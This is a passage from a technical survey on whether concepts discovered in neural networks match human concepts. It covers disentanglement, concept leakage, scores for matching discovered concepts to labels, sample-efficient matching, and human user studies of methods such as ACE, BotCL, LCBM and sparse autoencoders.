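- When the counterpart increases, the average value of $m_j$ always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. A disentangled variable can still fail the second. The hearts, ovals and squares from the beta-VAE tests come in six sizes. Suppose a variable takes the values 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3 for these sizes, from smallest to largest. It depends on size alone and determines the size exactly, so it is perfectly disentangled, and the mutual information gap would give it the maximum score. But raising it from 4 to 5 turns the smallest shape into the second largest, while someone who has named the variable "size" will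 expect the shape to grow only slightly.

Several discovered concepts may match the same human concept, as when one variable records temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. The conditions are too strict for some cases. Heart, oval and square have no natural order, so no variable can rise with "shape", and a network may describe a position by distance and angle instead of height and width. A second version of the definition therefore compares blocks of variables. It allows mixing within a block if people can understand the result. A 45-degree rotation of horizontal and vertical position passes, because rotated axes are still easy to understand, while the same rotation of colour and size fails. This version is harder to apply because only user studies can establish which mixtures people understand.

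### Concept leakage

A variable that breaks the first condition contains information that its name does not cover. Suppose we train an encoder with complete labels for shape and size, then freeze it. We then train a classifier to predict from these two variables alone whether the object is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size are unrelated to position, so the classifier should be right half the time. If it does better, information about position has leaked into the variables.

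Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) ran a version of this test in *GlanceNets*. In the training images, shape, size and rotation varied but position was almost constant. In the test images, position varied too, and the label depended on it alone. They measured leakage as twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. A concept bottleneck model leaked 80%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. Its encoder had not learned to ignore position, because position barely varied in training. Their own model avoids the problem by detecting unfamiliar images and leaving them unclassified. Without this step, the same model leaked 98%, so its concepts were no purer than those of the bottleneck model.

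Leakage also occurs on familiar images. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so a classifier cannot separate them by whether these two concepts are present. But if an encoder outputs 0.97 for "fur" on most cats and 0.93 on most dogs, the classifier can use that difference. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes this leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male". Concept accuracy does not reveal such cases. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it retains all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. High concept accuracy is evidence that a representation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

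The 2023 paper defines leakage $\Lambda$ as the gain in average log-likelihood from the best guess without the concepts to the best possible classifier with access to them. It proves that aligned concepts have $\Lambda = 0$. It also argues that $\Lambda = 0$ implies the concepts contain no information about position, but this step applies an inequality in the wrong direction, and a test with a single label can miss leakage. For example, a "size" variable that rises towards the top left corner and falls towards the bottom right contains information about position, but it doesn't help to separate the top right from the bottom left, so $\Lambda$ is zero for that label.

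Newer scores compare each predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ with its true value $c_i$. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two kinds, of which the first is based on the difference

$$I(\hat{c}_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y),$$

the extra information about the class $y$. The second measures extra information about the other concepts. Estimating such quantities is difficult. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, train classifiers to estimate a similar measure, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier. A low score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four architectures had almost no leakage of either kind, because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

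All these definitions assume that someone has already decided what the variable should mean. A discovered concept has no intended meaning until someone names it, so whether it leaks depends on the name. A variable that rises with both darkness and size leaks if we call it "dark", but not if we call it "dark and large".

### Finding the best assignment

Researchers compare discovered concepts with human ones using images that have concept labels. They compute the correlation between every discovered concept and every labelled one, then look for the best pairing. The table gives made-up absolute correlations for three discovered concepts.

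| | Dark wings | Hooked beak | Large body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Concept 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Concept 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Taking the highest number first pairs concept 1 with dark wings, which leaves 0.30 for concept 2 and hooked beak. With 0.70 for the last pair, the sum is 1.90. Pairing concept 1 with hooked beak and concept 2 with dark wings gives

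$$0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.35,$$

the highest sum of the six possible assignments. Standard algorithms find the best assignment without trying them all, in a time that grows with the cube of the number of concepts.

The mean correlation is the average over the chosen pairs, here 0.78. The average correlations reported for the iVAE simulations are scores of this kind. The Pearson correlation measures linear relations. The Spearman correlation uses ranks, so it equals 1 for any relation that always rises. Both are 0.09 for the shuffled size variable, so they do detect a failure of the second condition.

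### What the scores miss

The mean correlation is much less sensitive to mixing. After the 45-degree rotation of colour and size, each new variable has a correlation of 0.71 with both factors. The mean correlation is therefore also 0.71, which looks respectable even though each variable mixes the two factors equally.

A score called DCI, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018, does detect this. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Marconato and colleagues use a linear version, which predicts each human concept from all the discovered ones by linear regression. Let $\bar{b}_{ji}$ be the share of discovered concept $j$'s absolute weight that goes to human concept $i$. With $n$ human concepts, the disentanglement score of $j$ is

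$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{b}_{ji} \log_n \bar{b}_{ji}.$$

A discovered concept's score is 1 if all its weight goes to one human concept and 0 if the weight is spread evenly. The overall score is an average of these scores in which concepts with more weight count for more. For the rotated variables, every share is 0.5, so the overall score is 0.

DCI can still score a mixed variable higher than a pure one. Suppose concept 1 is the sum of darkness and size, and concept 2 is size. The regression recovers darkness as concept 1 minus concept 2, and size as concept 2. All of concept 1's weight goes to darkness, so the mixed variable scores 1, while the pure one has weight on both factors and scores 0. The linear version also underrates relations that are monotonic but nonlinear. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend testing the two conditions separately. For the first, they suggest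 an intervention-based score that measures how much a variable changes when one alters the other factors. For the second, they suggest a rank correlation between the size of a change in the human concept and the size of the network's response. This correlation does not directly check the direction of the change.

Some models represent a concept by a vector, for which a single correlation does not exist. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, propose the concept alignment score for this case. They cluster the vectors that represent concept $i$ in different images and check whether images in the same cluster have the same label:

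$$h_i = 1 - \frac{H(c_i \mid \text{cluster})}{H(c_i)} .$$

If half the images show hooked beaks, and two equal clusters contain 90% and 10% of such images, the result is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$. The final score averages over all concepts and over many numbers of clusters. With as many clusters as images, every cluster is uniform, so even random vectors get a positive score. The score also does not measure leakage. If a vector for "hooked beak" identifies the species, it predicts the smoothed CUB labels perfectly and gets a high score, whatever other information it contains.

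None of these scores works well when a human concept is split across several discovered ones. Suppose half of all birds have dark wings, and the method finds "black wings" and "brown wings", each in a quarter of the birds. Together they determine "dark wings" exactly, but each has a correlation of only 0.58 with it. A one-to-one assignment records one mediocre match and leaves the other concept unmatched. Linear DCI errs in the other direction, giving both concepts the maximum disentanglement score although neither means "dark". Its completeness score, which is unrelated to that of Yeh and colleagues, is lower because of the split. By the strict definition, the two concepts are not aligned with "dark wings", because black-winged and brown-winged birds are equally dark-winged but get different values for the discovered concepts. The concepts become aligned once the person's vocabulary includes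 both colours.

A large dictionary creates the opposite risk, that a feature will match a concept by chance. If labels for 100 images are compared with 32,000 random features, the best feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with the labels. Researchers can avoid this error by matching features to concepts on one set of images and scoring the matches on another.

### Learning the match from few labels

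Matching needs concept labels, but perhaps not many. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) first train a representation without concept labels, using methods such as the iVAE that identify the true variables up to order and a separate transformation of each. They assume that the human concepts are these same variables, again up to order and transformation. They then only have to learn which variable belongs to which concept and how to convert one into the other.

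Their first estimator turns each discovered variable $m_j$ into a list of $p$ features $\varphi(m_j)$, which can be the variable itself or a set of curves. It then predicts concept $c_i$ from the features of all $d$ variables by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \Big( c_i^{(\ell)} - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \varphi\big(m_j^{(\ell)}\big) \cdot \beta_i^j \Big)^2 + \lambda \sqrt{p} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lVert \beta_i^j \rVert ,$$

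where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. This is a Group Lasso. Its penalty tends to set all the coefficients of an unneeded variable to zero together, so ideally only the true counterpart keeps any. The final step is an assignment like the one in the table above, with the lengths $\lVert \beta_i^j \rVert$ in place of the correlations.

If the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the theorem guarantees the right assignment with probability $1 - \delta$ when $n$ exceeds

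$$\frac{64\, c^2 \sigma^2 \big(p + \sqrt{8p \log(d/\delta)} + 8 \log(d/\delta)\big)}{E^2} ,$$

where $E$ is half the length of the smallest true coefficient vector, and $c$ grows with the correlation between the discovered variables. Take ten uncorrelated variables with one feature each, where the right variable explains 80% of the variance in its concept. For 95% certainty, the bound requires about 3,200 labelled examples. For 100 variables, it requires about 4,500, so the number of concepts matters little. Correlation matters much more. If the variables may have correlations of up to 0.036, the requirement for ten variables rises to about 63,000, and above 0.07 the theorem no longer applies. Real concepts such as webbed feet and water exceed this easily.

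A second estimator uses kernels, which allow much more general transformations. Fokkema and colleagues prove that it finds the right assignment as the number of labels grows without limit, but they give no bound for a finite number.

In practice, far fewer labels were enough. The table shows the share of concepts with the wrong partner, averaged over 50 runs. The simulated time series have ten variables. The rendered objects vary in position, rotation, lighting and shape. Like the iVAE, DMS-VAE and CITRIS-VAE learn causal variables.

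| Representation and data | Matching method | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, time series | Linear Group Lasso | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| iVAE, time series | Linear Group Lasso | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| CITRIS-VAE, rendered objects | Linear Group Lasso | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CITRIS-VAE, rendered objects | Spearman correlation | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
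| CITRIS-VAE, rendered objects | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural network needed the fewest labels on the rendered objects but took about a hundred times as long to compute. For the time series, the assignment counted as correct was the one with the highest Pearson correlations on the test data, so those rows measure how few labels are enough to give the same assignment as many.

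A correct assignment can also be a poor match. With 10,000 labels, the linear estimator found the right partner for every iVAE variable in the time series, but these partners explained only 28% of the variance in the concepts, compared with 77% for DMS-VAE. More labels cannot separate variables that the representation has mixed. The assignment step always returns a partner for each concept, even if no good one exists.

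### Is a mismatch a fault?

Marconato and colleagues treat an explanation as a message, which fails if the listener attaches a different meaning to its words. They accept small differences, since people also communicate without agreeing exactly on what words mean. They require a match only for concepts that appear in the explanations, so a classifier of ripe apples needs "red" to match but not "blue". Because unlabelled data alone do not determine the concepts, they conclude that the method needs some information about the listener's vocabulary.

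Schrodi and colleagues, who built UCBM, object that a predefined list of concepts assumes we already know which ones a trained network has learned. They think the concepts should instead be those that best decompose the network's activations. As a check, they removed the blade from a picture of a saw, and the score of the corresponding concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. This concept had an obvious name, but the method did not require one.

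The two sides are partly talking about different properties. As Marconato and colleagues point out, alignment relates the concepts in an explanation to the person's concepts, while faithfulness relates them to the network's internal variables. An explanation can have either without the other. If a classifier relies on traces of JPEG compression, as in the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, an explanation in terms of beaks and wings would be easy to understand but wrong. An engineer looking for errors needs to know about the compression even if she has no word for it yet. A patient who wants to know why he received a diagnosis gains little from an accurate list of concepts he cannot interpret.

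Translating the network's variables into human concepts can take many examples. If the two are aligned, with each concept matching its own variable, changing each concept once is enough to find the matches, so 20 yes-or-no concepts need about 20 examples. If the network mixes the concepts in an arbitrary but reversible way, Marconato and colleagues estimate that translation may take up to $2^{20}$ examples, or about a million.

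Researchers also disagree about the value of information beyond the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see an advantage in concept vectors that capture meaningful properties nobody labelled, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that such vectors may be less interpretable than single numbers, since they tend to leak more information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models let information bypass the named concepts, and that blocking it can make their predictions substantially worse. In all these cases the extra information is useful to the classifier, but it helps a user only if a further step, such as Concept Splitting, makes it visible.

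Like the completeness score, matching scores cannot distinguish an unfamiliar concept that the network uses from a mixture that the discovery method produced, because both correlate poorly with every label. Changing the concept in the image and watching the network's output is a more direct test, but someone must first work out what to change.

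## How often discovered concepts match human ones

People can usually see what the examples of a discovered concept have in common, sometimes as easily as with concepts that researchers have labelled by hand. Discovered concepts match existing sets of labels much less closely. Few controlled studies have tested whether discovered concepts help people predict a network's output, and the results are mixed.

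### Finding the image that does not belong

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Fifteen questions used ACE's clusters of image segments, and another 15 used concepts from a hand-labelled data set. Participants were right 99% of the time for the discovered concepts and 97% for the labelled ones. ACE's clusters are therefore coherent, but both scores are too close to the maximum to show which kind of concept is more coherent.

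In a second test, participants saw two sets of four image segments, one from a single concept and the other from random parts of images of the same class. They picked the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time and then described it in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word for that concept or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both names fit the examples, but only "human" would also cover a picture of a hand.

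The difficulty of such questions depends on where the odd image comes from, so people's lower scores on CRAFT's version of the test don't prove that its concepts are less coherent than ACE's. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) measured this effect directly in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They used each of two networks, SeLa and MoCo, trained on ImageNet photographs without class labels, to divide the photographs into 3,000 clusters. Participants saw ten photographs from a cluster and chose which of two new ones belonged to it. The wrong option came either from anywhere else in the collection or from the most similar cluster. In another version, participants saw a short written description instead of the ten photographs.

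The researchers grouped the clusters by how well they agree with ImageNet's 1,000 labels:

$$\text{purity} = 1 - \frac{H(\text{label})}{\log 1000},$$

where $H(\text{label})$ is the uncertainty about the label of a photograph from the cluster. Purity is 1 if all the photographs share one label, and about 0.5 if they are spread evenly over 32 labels. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the groups, with SeLa first and MoCo second. Guessing would give 50%. Each figure for the discovered clusters comes from ten clusters and 600 answers.

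| Purity | Ten photographs, random wrong option | Ten photographs, similar wrong option | Written description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8% / 89.8% | 55.3% / 56.8% | 84.2% / 78.3% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 97.2% / 96.5% | 71.8% / 62.5% | 94.3% / 96.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 98.0% / 100.0% | 65.3% / 63.5% | 95.8% / 98.0% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8% / 99.2% | 72.2% / 74.8% | 98.8% / 98.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 99.0% | not tested | 95.6% |

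People recognised members of clusters with a purity between 0.5 and 0.6 almost as reliably as members of labelled classes, even though these clusters match no single ImageNet label well. Even high-purity clusters may not match labels one to one. SeLa split volleyball, which has a single ImageNet label, into separate indoor and beach clusters.

When the wrong option came from the most similar cluster, people had more trouble telling the two apart, and accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 clusters probably divide the photographs too finely. But they did not run this harder test on ImageNet's labelled classes, and people would also confuse some of those, such as similar breeds of dog. The drop therefore does not show that people would do better with labelled classes.

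A description sometimes helped more than examples. For SeLa's least pure clusters, a description raised accuracy from 72% to 84%. Some of these clusters consist of blurry or grainy pictures, and the description "low quality photo" makes this clearer than a few examples do.

The clusters from the two networks were also more similar to each other than to the ImageNet classes. On a scale from 0 to 100 that corrects for chance, their similarity was 44.0, compared with 40.7 between SeLa and ImageNet and 37.3 between MoCo and ImageNet. The equal number of clusters may explain part of this, but the two networks may also have found some of the same regularities that ImageNet's labels omit.

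### Groups of words

Dalvi and colleagues randomly sampled 279 of 1,000 word clusters from BERT's last layer and had three annotators read the words in their original sentences. The annotators judged 243 of the clusters (87%) to be meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also judged that merging a cluster with its neighbour in the clustering tree gave a meaningful larger group for 142 of 187 clusters.

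Drawing the clusters at random avoids showing only the best ones. However, the standard for "meaningful" was low. Any shared linguistic property was enough, including a capital letter or a position at the start of the sentence. Random groups of words might occasionally have passed too, but none were included for comparison.

The words in a meaningful cluster can share several properties, as the superlatives ending in "-est" do. A group of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence, would get four separate labels, for first name, German, footballer and position in the sentence.

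### Naming concepts in images

For BotCL, Wang and colleagues compared the discovered concepts with hand-marked regions and random regions. Participants saw images with a region highlighted and chose phrases for it from a fixed list, or "none of them" if they saw nothing consistent. Twenty people judged each handwritten-digit concept, and thirty judged each CUB bird concept. The table shows how often participants chose a description and how often two participants chose the same one.

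| Highlighted regions | Digits: chose a description | Digits: two people agreed | Birds: chose a description | Birds: two people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the researchers | 100.0% | 83.8% | 94.9% | 59.5% |
| Found by BotCL | 82.5% | 58.1% | 87.4% | 53.0% |
| Random scribbles | 12.2% | 16.3% | 21.2% | 19.8% |

BotCL's bird concepts came close to the hand-marked regions, but its digit concepts did not. The agreement of 59.5% is a useful baseline, because people often disagree even about regions that researchers chose for their meaning. ACE's 56% is not directly comparable, because it is the share of people who used the most common word. If 56% of 30 people use one word, 21% use another and everyone else uses a word of their own, only about 35% of pairs agree. ACE's participants also had to think of the word themselves, which makes agreement less likely.

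A highlighted region, like a saliency map, does not show which property matters, so people may call two different concepts "head". A third measure, the overlap between descriptions of different concepts, is consistent with this. For birds, the overlap was 0.549 with BotCL, 0.574 with random scribbles and 0.512 with regions the researchers marked by hand (lower is better). Participants therefore often described different bird concepts similarly, even with the hand-marked regions.

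De Santis and colleagues compared their model, LCBM, with BotCL in a study of 72 people. Each participant answered nine questions about each model, which involved finding the odd image among five, choosing a further image to complete a set of four, or giving a name of one or two words. Participants did better with LCBM, by up to 25% in finding the odd image and up to 64% in completing the set, and the names they gave were more similar.

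This study had no labelled or random concepts for comparison, so it ranks the two models without showing how close either comes to human concepts. BotCL may also have been at a disadvantage, since it classified only 51% of the CUB birds correctly in these experiments, compared with 74% in its own paper.

People can also find the odd image for the wrong reason. De Santis and colleagues point out that in one sample question, the odd image is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Either property gives the right answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the participant used, let alone which one the model represents.

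### Agreement with existing labels

Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 BERT clusters with existing linguistic categories. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the same category. Only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, and no other set of categories matched more than 10%. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad groups raised the part-of-speech matches to 50%. Many clusters that people find meaningful therefore don't match any part of speech.

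Agreement was much higher in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, where 83% to 87% of the clusters in the last layers of three language models matched a part of speech, probably because the models had been trained to predict parts of speech. Similarly, in models that classify sentences by sentiment, 67% to 95% of the clusters contained only positive or only negative sentences, so these clusters mostly reproduce the class labels. Some clusters that didn't match a part of speech were still easy to understand, such as one that grouped "Sweden" with "Swedish".

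A match can also hide that a cluster is more specific than the human label. For example, BERT has separate clusters for percentages and amounts of money, but both count as matches for the tag "cardinal number".

De Santis and colleagues tested LCBM on five data sets with labels that could serve as human concepts. They paired discovered and labelled concepts one to one and computed the F1 score, which is high if a concept is active in most images with the label and in few others.

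| Data set | Labels used as human concepts | LCBM | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, even or odd | 10 digits | 0.88 | 0.61 (self-explaining network) |
| Handwritten digits, sum of two | 10 digits | 0.81 | 0.58 (self-explaining network) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 groups of classes | 0.60 | 0.45 (Label-free CBM) |
| Skin lesions | 14 kinds of lesion | 0.58 | 0.58 (Label-free CBM) |
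| CUB | 112 attributes | 0.55 | 0.45 (Label-free CBM) |

In the first data set, the class labels marked only whether a digit was odd or even. LCBM still learned a separate concept for each digit, though the researchers had set the number of concepts to ten. LCBM's advantage over other methods is smaller on photographs, and it has none on skin lesions. The paper's text reports a lead of up to 0.36 over the next-best method, but the largest lead in its table is 0.27.

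CUB is the only one of these data sets whose labels describe properties like wing colour. LCBM's F1 score of 0.55 there is hard to judge without a result for random concepts, because it depends on how common the attributes are. If F1 measures how well a concept detects the presence of an attribute, a concept that is active in every image scores 0.33 for an attribute found in a fifth of the images and 0.67 for one found in half of them.

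LCBM's lead is much larger on the concept alignment score, where it scores 0.63 to 0.86 and no other model exceeds 0.27. But this score does not penalise leakage, and LCBM's embeddings could leak a lot of information, so the F1 scores are better evidence that the concepts themselves match human ones.

Artificial images allow a stricter test because the researchers know which concepts determine the classes. On the images of shapes from the BotCL experiments, ACE scored only 0.22 and PCA 0.16 for purity, which measures whether a concept covers a single shape. Both scores were far below those of BotCL and k-means. ACE scored low here even though people answered its odd-one-out test almost perfectly. The two tests use different images and different criteria, since people can recognise a group by anything its members share, while purity requires the group to match one particular concept.

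### Sparse autoencoders against methods that use labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with methods that learn from labelled examples. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 language models from existing descriptions of the autoencoders' features. Each concept had 144 training texts, and a language model wrote the half that expressed the concept. The test texts were harder, and some used a related word in another sense. For the concept of a river bank, for example, a text might mention a bank that lends money.

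One of the simplest supervised methods subtracts the average activation in texts without the concept from the average in texts with it:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}.$$

The method then scores a new text by the highest value of $h_i \cdot w$ among its tokens, where $h_i$ is the activation for token $i$. It was among the best at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders were not competitive, even though the list of concepts came from the autoencoders.

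This may be because the feature does not represent a single concept that people would recognise, or because it represents one that its automatic description misses. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the description does not reliably predict where the feature will be active.

Supervised methods also cost less than one might expect. According to Wu and colleagues, generating an example costs less than \$0.00006, so 144 examples cost less than one cent. This weakens the argument that labels are too expensive, at least for concepts a language model can write about.

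A newer study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), finds better matches by starting from labels that people wrote. It uses posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen looked for autoencoder features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. After discarding rare tags and features with little expected effect on the output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

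They then set each of these features to a high value while the model answered unrelated instructions, and another language model rated the answers. A good answer had to bring in the tagged topic, follow the instruction and be fluent. Setting the features this way worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as asking the model to include the topic. Some features therefore correspond to topics that people tag, and activating them makes the model write about those topics.

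However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches, so their result does not measure what share of an autoencoder's features have a human counterpart. It is also about steering the model's output, so it does not overturn the AxBench result on detecting concepts in text.

### Predicting the network and finding its errors

Laina and colleagues also tested, without participants, how well a cluster's description predicts which new images SeLa assigns to it. They entered each description into an image search engine and checked whether SeLa assigned the first ten results to that cluster. With automatic descriptions, SeLa assigned only 7.9% of the images to the described cluster, out of 3,000 clusters. For the clusters in the human study, the figure was 12.6% with automatic descriptions and 18.4% with descriptions written by people.

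These figures are far above chance, and images from the web may differ from those in ImageNet. The same automatic descriptions did much better in an easier test. Given one image found with a cluster's own description and another found with a different cluster's description, SeLa matched the right image to the cluster 91.2% of the time. A description can thus be good enough to choose between two images but too vague to predict which cluster an image will join, perhaps because many clusters fit the same few words.

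The CRAFT study is the most direct evidence that discovered concepts can help people predict a classifier's answers. Its explanations helped greatly with huskies and wolves but not at all with the two species of fox. Participants in the BotCL and LCBM studies described or matched concepts but did not predict the models' answers, so those studies do not show this benefit.

The number of concepts also limits how useful an explanation can be, even when people have labelled them all. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested explanations on 125 people, using 8, 16 or 32 labelled concepts or only example images. Participants shown 32 concepts saw five images instead of ten because the full study was too long and overwhelming. By comparison, UCBM's selector keeps an average of 42 concepts active per ImageNet image, though some may not matter for the predicted class.

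Researchers have found several possible errors by inspecting discovered concepts. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that BERT grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with words like "mothers" and "aunt", even in sentences that did not mention anyone's gender. Other clusters grouped names by region of origin. A loan decision should not depend on where a name comes from, but the clusters alone do not show that any classifier uses them. LCBM's predictions do depend on its concepts. One of these concepts grouped objects on a white background, and the model used it along with a concept for rats' heads to recognise a rat. The CIFAR-100 labels do not include backgrounds, so the background concept would match them poorly, although it may be the most useful concept for finding the model's weaknesses.

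Sinha and Zhang describe a more serious case, a self-explaining network trained on dashboard camera images. Its concepts mostly captured the background and missed red lights and stop lights. Adding a training term that compares pairs of images reduced the problem but did not remove it. People might find such background concepts coherent, so an odd-one-out test would not reveal that the important ones were missing.

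Sinha and Zhang also report that images of the same class often activate entirely different concepts, even when the model classifies them well. Some variation within a class is reasonable, but if two similar photographs of the same species get unrelated explanations, studying the explanation of one does not help a user predict the model's answer for the other.

These examples show that discovered concepts can reveal errors, but not how often users would find those errors. Measuring that would require a study that includes known errors and compares users who see the concepts with users who do not. The husky and wolf experiment comes close because the classifier had a known bias.

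### Which concepts and methods people have tested

Most studies show people the clearest examples of a concept, which can make its meaning seem narrower than it is. De Santis and colleagues drew the images in their study from the seven that activate each concept most strongly. In the task with two digits, the images that most strongly activated the concept for 9 showed the digit twice, so a viewer might have named it "two nines", even though the model also used such concepts when a digit appeared once. Laina and colleagues used random members of each cluster, which gives a fairer idea of what a user would encounter.

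Results also depend on which concepts are tested. Studies of StylEx tested only the highest-ranked coordinates. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) instead ran its odd-one-out test, with 42 people, on every concept that each method extracted across seven tasks. The participants also judged separately whether a concept was consistent, clear, relevant to the task and easy to understand. The answers can differ, since a group of capitalized words is consistent but may have nothing to do with the sentiment of a review.

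Evidence from people that discovered concepts match human ones is strongest for clustering and factorisation of image activations. Among the Bayesian models, LCBM has a user study, but the researchers named PACE's concepts themselves. StylEx is the best-tested image generator, while the evidence for InfoGAN and CLAP is mainly latent traversals that the researchers interpreted. Methods with causal constraints have hardly any evidence from people, since the researchers mostly judged by eye whether the concepts made sense. For sparse autoencoders in language models, other language models often write the descriptions and judge the results, as in AxBench, so many of these matches are with a language model's vocabulary and have not been checked with people.
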